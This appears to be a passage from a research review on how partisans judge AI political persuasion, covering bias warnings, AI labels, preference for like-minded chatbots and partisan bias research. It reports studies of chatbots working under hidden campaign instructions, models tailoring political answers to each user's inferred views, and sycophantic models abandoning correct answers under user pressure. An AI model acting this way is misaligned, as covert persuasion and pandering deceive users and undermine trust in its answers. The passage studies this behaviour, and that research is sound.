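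No group read that ChatGPT was biased toward their own party, so the experiment can't show whether people discount any biased source or only ones biased against their party. The general notice provides a little evidence on this question, because it mentioned possible bias and had no effect. But it also reassured people that AI companies work to reduce bias, which makes it a much weaker message than the partisan warnings.

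Participants may have taken "biased" to mean "unreliable" without working out which way to correct for the bias. If a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves reads that ChatGPT leans to the right, and ChatGPT then argues that they don't, the argument should be unusually convincing because it goes against ChatGPT's supposed leanings, just as a tobacco company's admission that smoking is dangerous would be. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fit the person's party. If people react to any bias this way, a warning that a chatbot favors their own party might also make them more skeptical.

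I would not be surprising if the opposite happened, though.

 A Republican who hears that ChatGPT leans to the right may decide that it can finally be trusted.

People can also discount a source without believing that anyone did anything wrong, and the shorter warning attributed the bias to lopsided training data rather than a deliberate plan. But the longer warning made people less willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and slightly less trusting of chatbots (by 0.10), which is closer to penalizing the chatbot.

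Learning which side an argument comes from doesn't always matter this much. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in the US and UK. Participants were about equally open to alternative views whether a counterargument came from a supporter of their own party or of the other party. Evidence and a respectful tone made them more open. The results may differ because a party label only identifies the speaker, while a bias warning gives people a reason to doubt the content.

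### The advantage of seeming neutral

An "AI-generated" label identifies the source of a message but not its purpose or the side it serves. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than those without a label, a difference well within chance.

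In this case, the label gave many people new information, since only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message. So, at least for written messages, AI labels don't fail only because people already know that an AI is the author.

Gallegos and colleagues found no difference by political party either, but this is a weak test. According to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), only 20 percent of participants supported the Republicans. That leaves roughly 100 Republicans for each version of the label. The researchers also chose policies that weren't very polarized, so most messages had no obvious partisan side.

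Sometimes an AI source makes people more open to the other side. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,116 people read arguments against their own views. Everyone in an experiment read the same message, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a person or group. When the topic was universal healthcare, people rated ChatGPT as less biased than a human expert (4.21 against 5.06) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54). In later experiments, people were more receptive to arguments about vaccines from an AI than from a social media influencer, and to arguments about gun control from an AI than from an advocacy group.

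An AI can easily outperform an influencer or an advocacy group because both have an obvious motive. The AI's advantage also depended partly on people's belief that it wasn't trying to persuade them. A campaign's chatbot benefits from that belief, even though it is false, until people are told the chatbot's purpose. This would explain why disclosing a chatbot's purpose halves its effect, while disclosing that it is a chatbot doesn't change it.

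Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, found much less goodwill toward AI. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of news posts and asked which they trusted more and which they would rather read. People rated news attributed to AI as badly as news from the other side's outlets, and strongly preferred outlets that shared their politics. Seeming neutral mattered less than being on the reader's side. Perhaps people like debating with an AI but don't like getting news from one.

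Lu and colleagues only used messages that opposed the reader's view, so they can't show whether people also prefer an AI to a human when the message agrees with them. But persuasion toward one's own side is not harmless. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments by Robb Willer's team in which AI-written messages most strongly affected people who already supported the policy. Those readers didn't know who had written the messages.

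### The missing experiment

To settle this question, an experiment would have to tell participants the AI's instructions and vary which party those instructions favor. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* comes closest, because its participants knew whether their chatbot represented Democrats or Republicans. But the study was about polarization, and a chatbot that openly represents a party differs from one with secret instructions.

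In a better design, a chatbot would covertly argue for a policy that neither party has adopted. Participants would then be randomly assigned to learn that the sponsor was their own party's campaign, the other party's campaign or a nonpartisan group. Half of them would also read the chatbot's instructions and the sponsor's admission that it wrote them. Everyone would then rate how acceptable the sponsor's conduct was and decide whether to sign a real petition against it.

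The disclosure comes after the conversation because people who know about the instructions beforehand argue more, which changes the conversation. This order also resembles how voters would learn of a real case, from the news. Using an obscure policy separates party loyalty from agreement on the issue, which usually go together. A second version could use real candidates, where the party has more to gain, if the researchers check that both chatbots are equally accurate.

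The researchers should also name the party outright, because people don't reliably recognize a chatbot's politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people whose fact-checking chatbot had opposing politics felt further from it politically than people whose chatbot shared their politics, but the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal.

With T for average acceptability, as before, the result of interest is how much the own-side gap changes when people read the instructions:

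change = [T(own, told) − T(other, told)] − [T(own, not told) − T(other, not told)]

Suppose the gap is 0.6 points among people who haven't read the instructions. If it falls to 0.1 among those who have, most of the leniency came from not realizing what the chatbot was doing, and disclosure would remove most of it. If it stays at 0.6, people know what their side did and mind it less than they would from the other side. If it grows to 0.9, disclosure mainly gives partisans stronger grounds for criticizing the other party. Comparing these ratings with those for the nonpartisan version would show how much of the gap comes from leniency toward one's own side and how much from severity toward the other.

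The experiment would have to be large. Galak and Critcher found a gap of roughly 0.7 points for politicians' falsehoods, and acceptability ratings in the UK chatbot experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that much variation, the four groups in the formula would need about 2,000 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that disclosure had halved a 0.7-point gap. If the gap were 0.3 points, as in the study of parties' deepfakes, the experiment would need about 11,000 people.

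## Whether people choose and rely on AI that agrees with them

People in the disclosure experiments could say they disliked what a chatbot was doing, but they couldn't switch to another one. Outside an experiment they can, so their choice of AI is another sign of what they tolerate. Several studies find that people prefer and trust AI that shares their politics, while the largest survey on political slant finds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all prefer unslanted answers. These findings appear to conflict, but much of the conflict goes away once disliking AI that opposes one's views is separated from wanting AI that agrees with them.

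Choosing an AI that agrees with you is also weaker evidence that you tolerate manipulation than it seems. A conservative who picks an openly conservative chatbot knows its slant, so nobody has manipulated her. She would show tolerance of manipulation only if she kept using a chatbot after finding out that it had hidden its slant.

### Preferring AI from one's own side

*How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 513 people saw politically biased text or images from an AI. Participants who thought the bias matched their own politics accepted and relied on the AI more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to support using it to approve loans or moderate social media.

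Messer attributes this to people treating AI as a social actor and taking its agreement as a sign of objectivity. If so, political agreement can lead people to trust an AI with unrelated tasks, such as judging loan applications, even though its views on immigration don't indicate how well it would do them. However, the result is based on how politically aligned participants thought the AI was with them, and people who already liked AI may have been quicker to see it as being on their side.

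People don't seem to go to chatbots for political agreement. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of selective exposure (seeking out information that supports one's views) in political conversations with ChatGPT. The first, which examined what two samples of about 500 people asked ChatGPT, found limited evidence that they sought support for their views and no evidence that they avoided opposing ones.

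The preference was clearer once people had an answer to react to. In the second study, 970 people read a ChatGPT answer that agreed with them, disagreed with them or gave both sides. They found the disagreeing answers least credible, and reading one made them seek more information that supported their own view. In the third study, 495 people choosing among ChatGPT's arguments picked more from their own side than from the other.

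In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots and listed some of the news sources each would use. One list included *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2 percent chose the right-leaning one. The experiment offered no neutral chatbot, so it shows only that most people preferred their own side's chatbot to the other side's.

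People's politics had much less effect on which chatbot they believed. In a companion study, He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots in turn. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a 5-point scale. Whether the chatbot shared their politics hardly mattered, except that a chatbot people saw as politically distant was less convincing about true headlines that favored the other side. People also believed the chatbots' mistakes, and their trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot gave the wrong verdict on it.

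This seems to conflict with Messer's finding that people rely more on AI they see as aligned with them, but the two studies measured different kinds of reliance. Someone who reads a fact-check can look at the evidence and the links, while someone who gives an AI access to her phone has to trust the AI itself.

The preference for one's own side seems stronger for news. Zoizner and colleagues found that participants preferred like-minded outlets to AI on both polarizing and non-polarizing issues, regardless of their prior views of AI.

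### Preferring answers without a slant

The main evidence that people prefer neutrality comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of anonymous answers, which produced 180,126 evaluations. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and in which direction.

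Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. One answer, from an Alibaba model, was an argument that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

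In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives results from a later round, in the late summer of 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Supporters of each party thought more highly of answers slanted toward their own side than supporters of the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant.

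Democrats did not give the best ratings to answers they thought leaned Democratic, which suggests that people don't want AI to take their side. But the evaluators themselves decided which answers were slanted, and people often mistake agreement for fairness. A Democrat who found a mildly liberal answer sensible may have called it unslanted and rated it highly for the same reason. The ratings therefore show that people dislike slant they notice, but not that they dislike all slant toward their own side.

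Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also ran a test that avoids this problem by instructing the models to be neutral. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced the perceived left-wing slant, "particularly among Republicans", and made users more satisfied. One version of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's abstract says that users on average became more interested in using the models in the future, but another mentions only a modest increase among Republicans.

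The difference between those two versions matters because most of the models leaned left to begin with. Making them more neutral also moved them closer to Republicans, so a Republican who only wanted an AI that agreed with her would have welcomed the change too. Democrats are the better test because the change moved the models away from their side. If their interest didn't fall, that suggests they don't much mind losing an AI that leans their way, but it doesn't show that they prefer a neutral one.

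### Disliking opposition more than wanting agreement

To separate the two motives, a study needs answers that agree with people, answers that disagree with them, and balanced ones. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. Its 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four of 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and read one AI answer on each. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer favoring each side and a balanced answer that gave the two sides equal space. Participants didn't know how the researchers had prompted the AI.

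The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

| Participant's position | Answer from own side | Balanced answer | Answer from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| More liberal | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Both groups approved of answers from their own side 0.27 points more than answers from the other side. With the balanced answer as the neutral version N in the formula for the own-side gap, they approved of answers from their own side 0.06 points more than the balanced answer, and of the balanced answer 0.21 points more than answers from the other side. So more than three-quarters of the difference is dislike of answers that argue against their own view.

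These numbers account for much of the conflict. He and colleagues offered one chatbot from each side, so the choice between them reflects the whole 0.27-point difference. Without the opposing option, the preference for agreement is small enough for other features of the answers or the survey to cancel out.

Stray and colleagues' results also help explain why neutrality appealed more to Republicans in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. When GPT-5.4 had no instructions to take a side or be balanced, its answers scored 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Its balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than these defaults among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. A company that made such a model more balanced would therefore gain approval from conservatives and lose only a little from liberals.

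On some issues, people preferred an answer from their own side over a balanced one much more strongly than they did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one from their own side. On shifting police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower for the balanced answer. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that "there are not two sides of this coin". People who feel this way may think a neutral AI makes a view seem more respectable than it should.

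### One answer or two, and one chatbot at a time

Neutral answers came first in Hall's results but slightly behind agreeable ones in Stray and colleagues' data. One possible reason is that Hall's respondents saw two answers together. An answer that leaves out the case for the death penalty looks more one-sided next to one that includes it. Hall's survey also asked people to look for bias, which may have led them to judge the answers more impartially than they would as users. Stray and colleagues' participants read each answer on its own, which is closer to ordinary use, although their questionnaire also mentioned bias and fairness.

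The comparison is suggestive at best because the studies tested different kinds of answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly tested what models write by default, while Stray and colleagues commissioned openly one-sided arguments. A cleaner test would randomly show the same answers either alone or in pairs, but nobody seems to have run one. Some evidence also suggests that people don't turn away from neutral AI when they have only one chatbot to talk to. In the small experiment by Song et al. on preparing for an online discussion, people trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that reinforced their opinion.

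Stray and colleagues' fairness ratings suggest a different explanation. People rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, with an average difference of no more than 2 percent. If people don't see agreeable answers as unfair, they can sincerely say they want neutral AI and still be happy with one that leans their way. The two preferences would conflict only if the slant were obvious or people saw a better answer alongside it.

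### Being agreeable without taking a side

An AI can also validate its users without favoring any party. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. They instructed two other versions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

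Participants rated the objective version lowest. On 5-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. People also found it less respectful than any of the others, but they talked to it for about as long.

Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version without special instructions, probably because that version was already agreeable. On three sets of test questions where a simulated user stated an opinion, it agreed with the user 71.7 to 79.9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would have been neutral. So people seem to reward an AI for not challenging them, but only up to a point.

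In a separate test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap. The participants never saw these test answers, so the gap doesn't mean that people knowingly chose falsehoods.

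The researchers also couldn't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it. If they disliked the way it was expressed, a warmer tone could close much of the gap without making the AI less accurate. The objective version was also critical rather than balanced, so its low ratings are further evidence that people dislike opposition. The same is true of the experiments by Rathje and Cheng and their colleagues, which mainly compared agreeable AI with AI that challenged the user.

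### Choosing an AI for its reputation

Outside experiments, people are more likely to choose a chatbot by who owns it and what they have heard about it than by comparing chatbots on 30 political questions. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analyzed 1,671,841 fact-check requests from February to September 2025 on the social network X, all addressed to Grok or Perplexity, two AI systems that answer users there. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

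During the same months, respondents in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall judged the models from xAI, the company behind Grok, to be among the most left-leaning. Republicans were apparently choosing an AI that had a conservative reputation but gave left-leaning answers, at least on contested policy questions. Elon Musk's ownership of xAI and his long-standing criticism of "woke" AI probably influenced that choice more than the answers did. Renault and colleagues also found that partisans disagreed more about Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but knowing that Perplexity had written a fact-check did not have this effect.

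Usage figures are weak evidence that people want slanted answers. Republicans who chose Grok may have wanted a chatbot that agreed with them, or they may have thought Grok was fair and the other chatbots were biased. Some people may have asked Grok simply because X promotes it.

Chatbots built for one political side haven't always worked as advertised. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in late 2025. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, consistently scored as right-wing overall and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. But when asked each question repeatedly, it gave varying answers to 42.5 percent of them, and it garbled some of the answer options.

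Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored left of center on both quizzes. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier tests, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". These quizzes are a crude measure, and Brookings didn't study whether users were satisfied. Still, the results suggest that conservatives who wanted a competent conservative chatbot in 2025 had few options, so low use of such chatbots would be poor evidence of low demand.

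### What developers gain by adapting to each user

A chatbot can agree with users on both sides by inferring each user's politics and adjusting its answers. Stray and colleagues' approval scores show why a company might want this. If its users are split evenly on an issue, average approval is 0.61 when everyone gets the same one-sided answer, about 0.69 when everyone gets the balanced answer, and about 0.75 when each user gets an answer from their own side.

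A company that has to give everyone the same answer therefore does best with balance. One that can tell its users apart does best by agreeing with each of them, provided that it guesses their politics well enough. If it guesses right with probability p, average approval is

0.745 × p + 0.475 × (1 − p)

This exceeds the balanced answer's 0.685 when p is above about 78 percent. The calculation assumes the company cares only about approval and that mistaken guesses are no worse than the opposing answers in the study. The reward also averages only 0.06 points, but it would be larger on issues such as abortion.

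AI models can learn to adapt to users without anyone planning it, because developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers and raters tend to prefer agreement. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) describes the resulting policy as a tradeoff. A direct answer on abortion can embarrass the company, an agreeable one means telling different people different things, and a refusal is unhelpful.

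Timoneda tested how six AI systems handled this tradeoff in 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated users differed only in the political views they revealed. Each then asked the same question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position and shifted it toward the user's politics. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position every time. Claude refused in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 usually refused too, but when it answered, it agreed with strong conservatives and gave strong liberals answers near the middle of the scale.

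All six systems tended to agree with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back from agreeing about abortion were capable of it. Developers with similar users handled the tradeoff very differently, which suggests that user approval doesn't dictate how a company's AI behaves.

Most of the systems gave everyone the scientific consensus on climate change. Grok was the main exception, and about a quarter of its answers to skeptics said that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that chatbots adapted more on factual topics. In its conversations, AI-generated personas that never stated their ideology talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the persona's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources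 to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This is compatible with Timoneda's results, since a chatbot can state the consensus to everyone but sound less sure of it with skeptics.

The audits had mixed results on which side models accommodate more. Grok 4.3 favored conservatives on abortion, but *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models from several families were more receptive to left-leaning users. All of these audits used simulated users or records of past conversations, so none measured whether people noticed the adaptation or would have minded it.

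Such adaptation is hard to spot from a single conversation, and even an audit can miss it. Timoneda asked Grok 3 the same abortion questions five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with liberals as well as conservatives, but Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals. With refusals counted as neutral, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, a difference that barely reflects the change.

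## Whether one party is more tolerant than the other

In the deepfake experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, supporters of both parties favored their own side to a similar degree, with a gap of about 0.3 points in each party.

Establishing that two gaps are equal takes far more data than establishing that each exists. The party difference is one estimated gap minus another, so it contains the random error of both. Suppose a study has just enough Democrats to detect their gap, and just as many Republicans. To detect a party difference half the size of that gap, it would need eight times as many people, because the second gap's error doubles the required sample and halving the effect quadruples it. Few studies are that large, so "no significant difference between the parties" often means only that the study was too small to detect one.

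### The dispute over partisan bias

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 US experiments with 18,815 participants in total. In each experiment, people evaluated nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. For example, some read that Democrats in Congress supported a welfare policy, and others read that Republicans supported the same policy.

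People on both sides evaluated information more favorably when it suited them. The average correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, or roughly half a standard deviation each. Ditto and colleagues also compared the two sides within each experiment, and the average difference was 0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038.

Individual experiments varied much more. In Bullock's 2011 experiment on health care, the correlation was 0.106 for liberals and 0.449 for conservatives. In a 2013 experiment by Crawford and colleagues on several social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals and −0.201 for conservatives, who apparently preferred the liberal version. Citing only one experiment can therefore make either side look worse.

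Five of the 51 experiments were about methods of influence, so they are more relevant to AI manipulation than the rest. Four were early versions of the nudge experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues. The fifth, by Claassen and Ensley, was about campaign tricks, and its correlations were 0.167 for liberals and 0.227 for conservatives. The difference between the two sides was not statistically significant in any of the five.

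Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion. They objected mainly that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between liberals and conservatives. If so, averaging the 51 experiments would not correct for those choices.

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), a reply from Ditto's team, argued that most of the researchers weren't comparing liberals with conservatives, and so had little reason to steer toward a particular answer. A mostly liberal group of researchers might just as easily have picked topics that hid liberal bias. The reply also argued that a fair comparison has to give both sides similar motives and opportunities to be biased. That is right for a question about psychology, but it means the meta-analysis can't show which side is more biased about the political claims people actually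 encounter, which may not be balanced.

Baron and Jost also argue that the "bias" may be rational, because people should judge new information partly by what they already know. Ditto's team replies that prior beliefs should affect someone's conclusion but not her assessment of how good the new evidence is, because otherwise no evidence could change her mind. This goes a little too far, since it is reasonable to doubt a thermometer that reads 40 degrees in a snowstorm. However, Baron and Jost's objection mainly concerns whether the pattern should be called bias, and it gives no reason to expect a stronger pattern on one side.

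### Later attempts to settle it

In *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Guay and Johnston (2021) tested a psychological theory of why conservatives would be more biased than liberals. Conservatives tend to report a greater need for certainty, which might make them resist unwelcome information. In two national survey experiments, they found little evidence that conservatives were more biased and no evidence that a need for certainty increased bias.

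In one experiment, people had to interpret figures from a study, which could mean working out whether 107 out of 128 is a larger share than 223 out of 298. In the other, they judged whether a study had enough participants and whether it supported a causal claim. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. They suspected that differences in arithmetic skill could have hidden a difference in bias, but Democrats answered 43 percent of the math questions correctly and Republicans 44 percent. The results also held when they changed the control variables.

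Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, addressed the problem of topic selection by drawing 80 political news items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites. Each of 1,393 Americans rated the accuracy of eight items on a scale from 0 to 6. Liberals were better than conservatives at telling true news from false, but also more influenced by whether an item suited their politics. Extremely liberal people rated congenial news an estimated 0.56 points more accurate than uncongenial news. The difference was not statistically significant among extremely conservative people.

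Random sampling did produce a difference between the sides, as Baron and Jost's objection would suggest, but in the opposite direction from the one they expected. The mix of news items probably explains part of this difference. The false items leaned conservative, so correctly rejecting them made conservatives look less biased and liberals look more biased. When true and false news were analyzed separately, the difference was close to zero for true news and not statistically significant for false news. It also tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg balanced the items politically.

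Taken together, this research makes a large, general difference between liberals and conservatives unlikely. But most of it concerns how people evaluate information and policies, and someone can assess evidence fairly while still excusing their own party's dishonest tactics.

### Breaking democratic rules for one's own party

Research on undemocratic conduct is closer to the question. Paul Teas's *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) reports two experiments with 2,352 people on violations of democratic norms that helped the respondent's party, hurt it, or did neither. Petrova's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (2026) describes the scenarios and results.

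The first experiment had 980 participants and three invented news stories. In one, an official drastically shortened the period for voting by mail. In another, a governor ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, and in the third, a governor vetoed a popular bill from the opposing party. Supporters of both parties objected less when the conduct helped their side and more when it hurt their side.

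Republicans were less opposed than Democrats to restricting mail voting even when their party gained nothing from it, which is a difference in overall tolerance. Their opposition also fell more sharply than Democrats' when a violation helped their party, which suggests a larger own-side gap.

Teas then tested two other violations with 1,372 new participants. In one, a governor cut election funding so that polling places in certain areas closed. In the other, a president designated a domestic political group as a terrorist organization, which barred its members from running for office. This time Republicans and Democrats responded almost identically. Republicans were no more tolerant of closing polling places, and a benefit to their own party affected both groups about equally.

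Teas concludes that the earlier difference came from mail voting, which party leaders had spent years attacking or defending. A Republican who thinks mail ballots invite fraud may see a shorter voting period as a safeguard, whichever party benefits. A Democrat who sees the same change as voter suppression may oppose it so strongly that even a benefit to her party would hardly soften her answer. Her answers would then differ little depending on which party benefits, even if she were just as partisan on other issues.

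This is plausible, but the scenario wasn't the only thing that changed. Participants in the mail-voting experiment read several stories, while those in the later experiment read only one. The later experiment also divided participants by two scenarios, two parties and three possible beneficiaries. If the groups were equal in size, only about 115 people from each party read each version, which is too few to rule out a moderate party difference within one scenario.

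Teas also found that Republicans rated violations that helped them as fair, but not as more democratic. They seem to have known that the conduct was undemocratic and accepted it as part of political competition. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, by contrast, right-wing respondents considered undemocratic conduct by their own side at least as democratic as rule-abiding conduct by the left, and this kind of rationalization appeared across the political spectrum. For AI, this difference matters because a clearer rule might change the mind of a voter who thinks her party's deepfake broke no rule, but would be less likely to sway one who already knows the rule and considers the deepfake fair play.

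### Which party is in power

In surveys of democratic norms, the effect of holding power can also look like a difference between parties. Studies during Trump's first term found that Republicans supported norm violations more than Democrats did. But if a survey asks whether "the president" may ignore Congress, one party's supporters are judging their own leader and the other's are judging an opponent. The president's party would then look more tolerant even if both parties' supporters favored their own side equally.

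*It's Not Just Trump* covers 2006 to 2021 and finds that, in both parties, support for norm violations depended on whether the respondent's own party held the presidency. PsyPost's *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions* reports that average support across 16 kinds of norm erosion was similar among Democrats and Republicans. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (2021) finds that, among people with the strongest feelings for their own party and against the other, Democrats opposed constitutional protections in 2012, under Barack Obama, and Republicans opposed them in 2019, under Donald Trump. A 2026 survey about the federal government using chatbots to promote its policies would therefore have trouble separating a difference between the parties from the effect of holding the presidency.

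When the president's party is not an issue, the parties differ little in their general support for norm violations. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that the largest gap was 5.2 percentage points, on whether politicians should put loyalty to their party above the Constitution in a contested election. Republicans supported this more, but each party was more permissive than the other on two of the norms.

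Some evidence points to a difference between the parties. *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports research by Annemarie Walter and a co-author, who found that Republican voters, unlike Democrats, were lenient toward moral misconduct by their own politicians. A difference between the parties may also reflect how polarized their members are. Gallup found that highly polarized people tolerated norm violations more, regardless of party, and that Republicans were more polarized on average. An equally polarized Republican and Democrat might therefore be equally tolerant, even if Republicans were more tolerant on average.

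### What the AI studies show by party

No AI experiment so far has set out to measure whether the own-side gap differs between the parties. Jungherr and colleagues came closest, but their study was too small for that comparison, even with almost 1,500 supporters of each party. A rough calculation suggests it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 points or more, which is larger than either party's entire gap.

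The other AI studies did not measure whether one party is more tolerant of manipulation in its favor. Stray and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives favored AI answers from their own side equally, but those answers were openly one-sided. Fisher and colleagues found that both parties were equally likely to suspect the study's biased chatbot, but this shows whether people notice bias, not whether they tolerate it. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people only about bias against their own party, so their experiment had no own-side condition. Galak and Critcher studied human politicians' falsehoods and estimated that conservatives and liberals had similar gaps between their acceptance of their own side's falsehoods and the other side's.

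In He and colleagues' experiment, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to choose their own side's fact-checking chatbot. But the chatbots used different sources, so this gap may not reflect a difference in tolerance for manipulation. A conservative who avoided the chatbot that used Breitbart may have doubted Breitbart's accuracy, and she could still be very forgiving of a deceptive chatbot from her own party.

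### Attitudes to AI and complaints about bias

General opinions of AI don't measure the gap either. In the 2024 deepfake experiment, Republicans who had read nothing were more likely than Democrats to want to halt powerful AI. But someone who wants to halt all AI may judge both parties' deepfakes equally harshly, and an AI enthusiast may condemn only the other party's.

Complaints about biased AI are even easier to misread, because the two parties encounter different kinds of bias. Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots than Democrats do, while Republican groups produced most of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Even if both parties gave their own side the same extra leniency, Republicans would therefore seem less tolerant of slanted chatbots and Democrats less tolerant of AI ads.

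Opinion on AI ads could also split by party, as it did on mail voting. If Republican leaders keep defending the ads and Democratic leaders keep attacking them, their supporters may adopt those positions as principles and apply them whichever party benefits. A survey could then find a real party difference on AI ads that doesn't extend to chatbots with secret instructions.

### Outside the United States

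All 51 experiments in Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis used American participants, and most of the research on norm violations is also American. Own-side leniency exists elsewhere too. In an experiment in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United States, researchers asked participants how severely to punish politicians who had broken a local mask rule, and found partisan bias in the answers.

The evidence on AI is thinner. In the UK chatbot experiment, supporters of a policy were more forgiving than opponents, but the campaign wasn't linked to a party. Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland involved real candidates, but they measured persuasion, not whether voters objected to it. Nobody seems to have named the parties in a multiparty system and measured whether people tolerate AI manipulation more when it favors their own side.

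Such a study would first have to decide what counts as the other side. With two parties, each voter has one own-side rating and one other-side rating. With more parties, the gap for supporters of party A depends on the comparison party k:

gap(A, k) = T(A's supporters, A benefits) − T(A's supporters, k benefits)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that party A's supporters rate a deepfake's acceptability at 4.2 when it helps A, 3.9 when it helps A's coalition partner B, and 2.7 when it helps their rival C. The gap is 0.3 points between A and B and 1.5 between A and C. Averaging the two gaps to 0.9 would hide that A's supporters treat B almost like their own party. If C is an extremist party, part of the 1.5-point gap may reflect fear of what C would do with power rather than a softer standard for A.

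Voters in multiparty systems may also punish manipulation more, even if they tolerate it just as much. An American Democrat disgusted by her party's deepfake has few ways to punish the party in a general election without helping Republicans. A Dutch or German voter can often switch to a party with similar policies. A larger loss of votes in such a country could therefore reflect how easily voters can switch parties rather than a smaller own-side gap.

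## Public demand for neutral AI and for rules against manipulation

Most Americans say campaigns shouldn't use AI to deceive voters and should disclose any use of it. The polls rarely name a party, so people can answer without thinking about how a rule would hurt their own side.

### What people say they want

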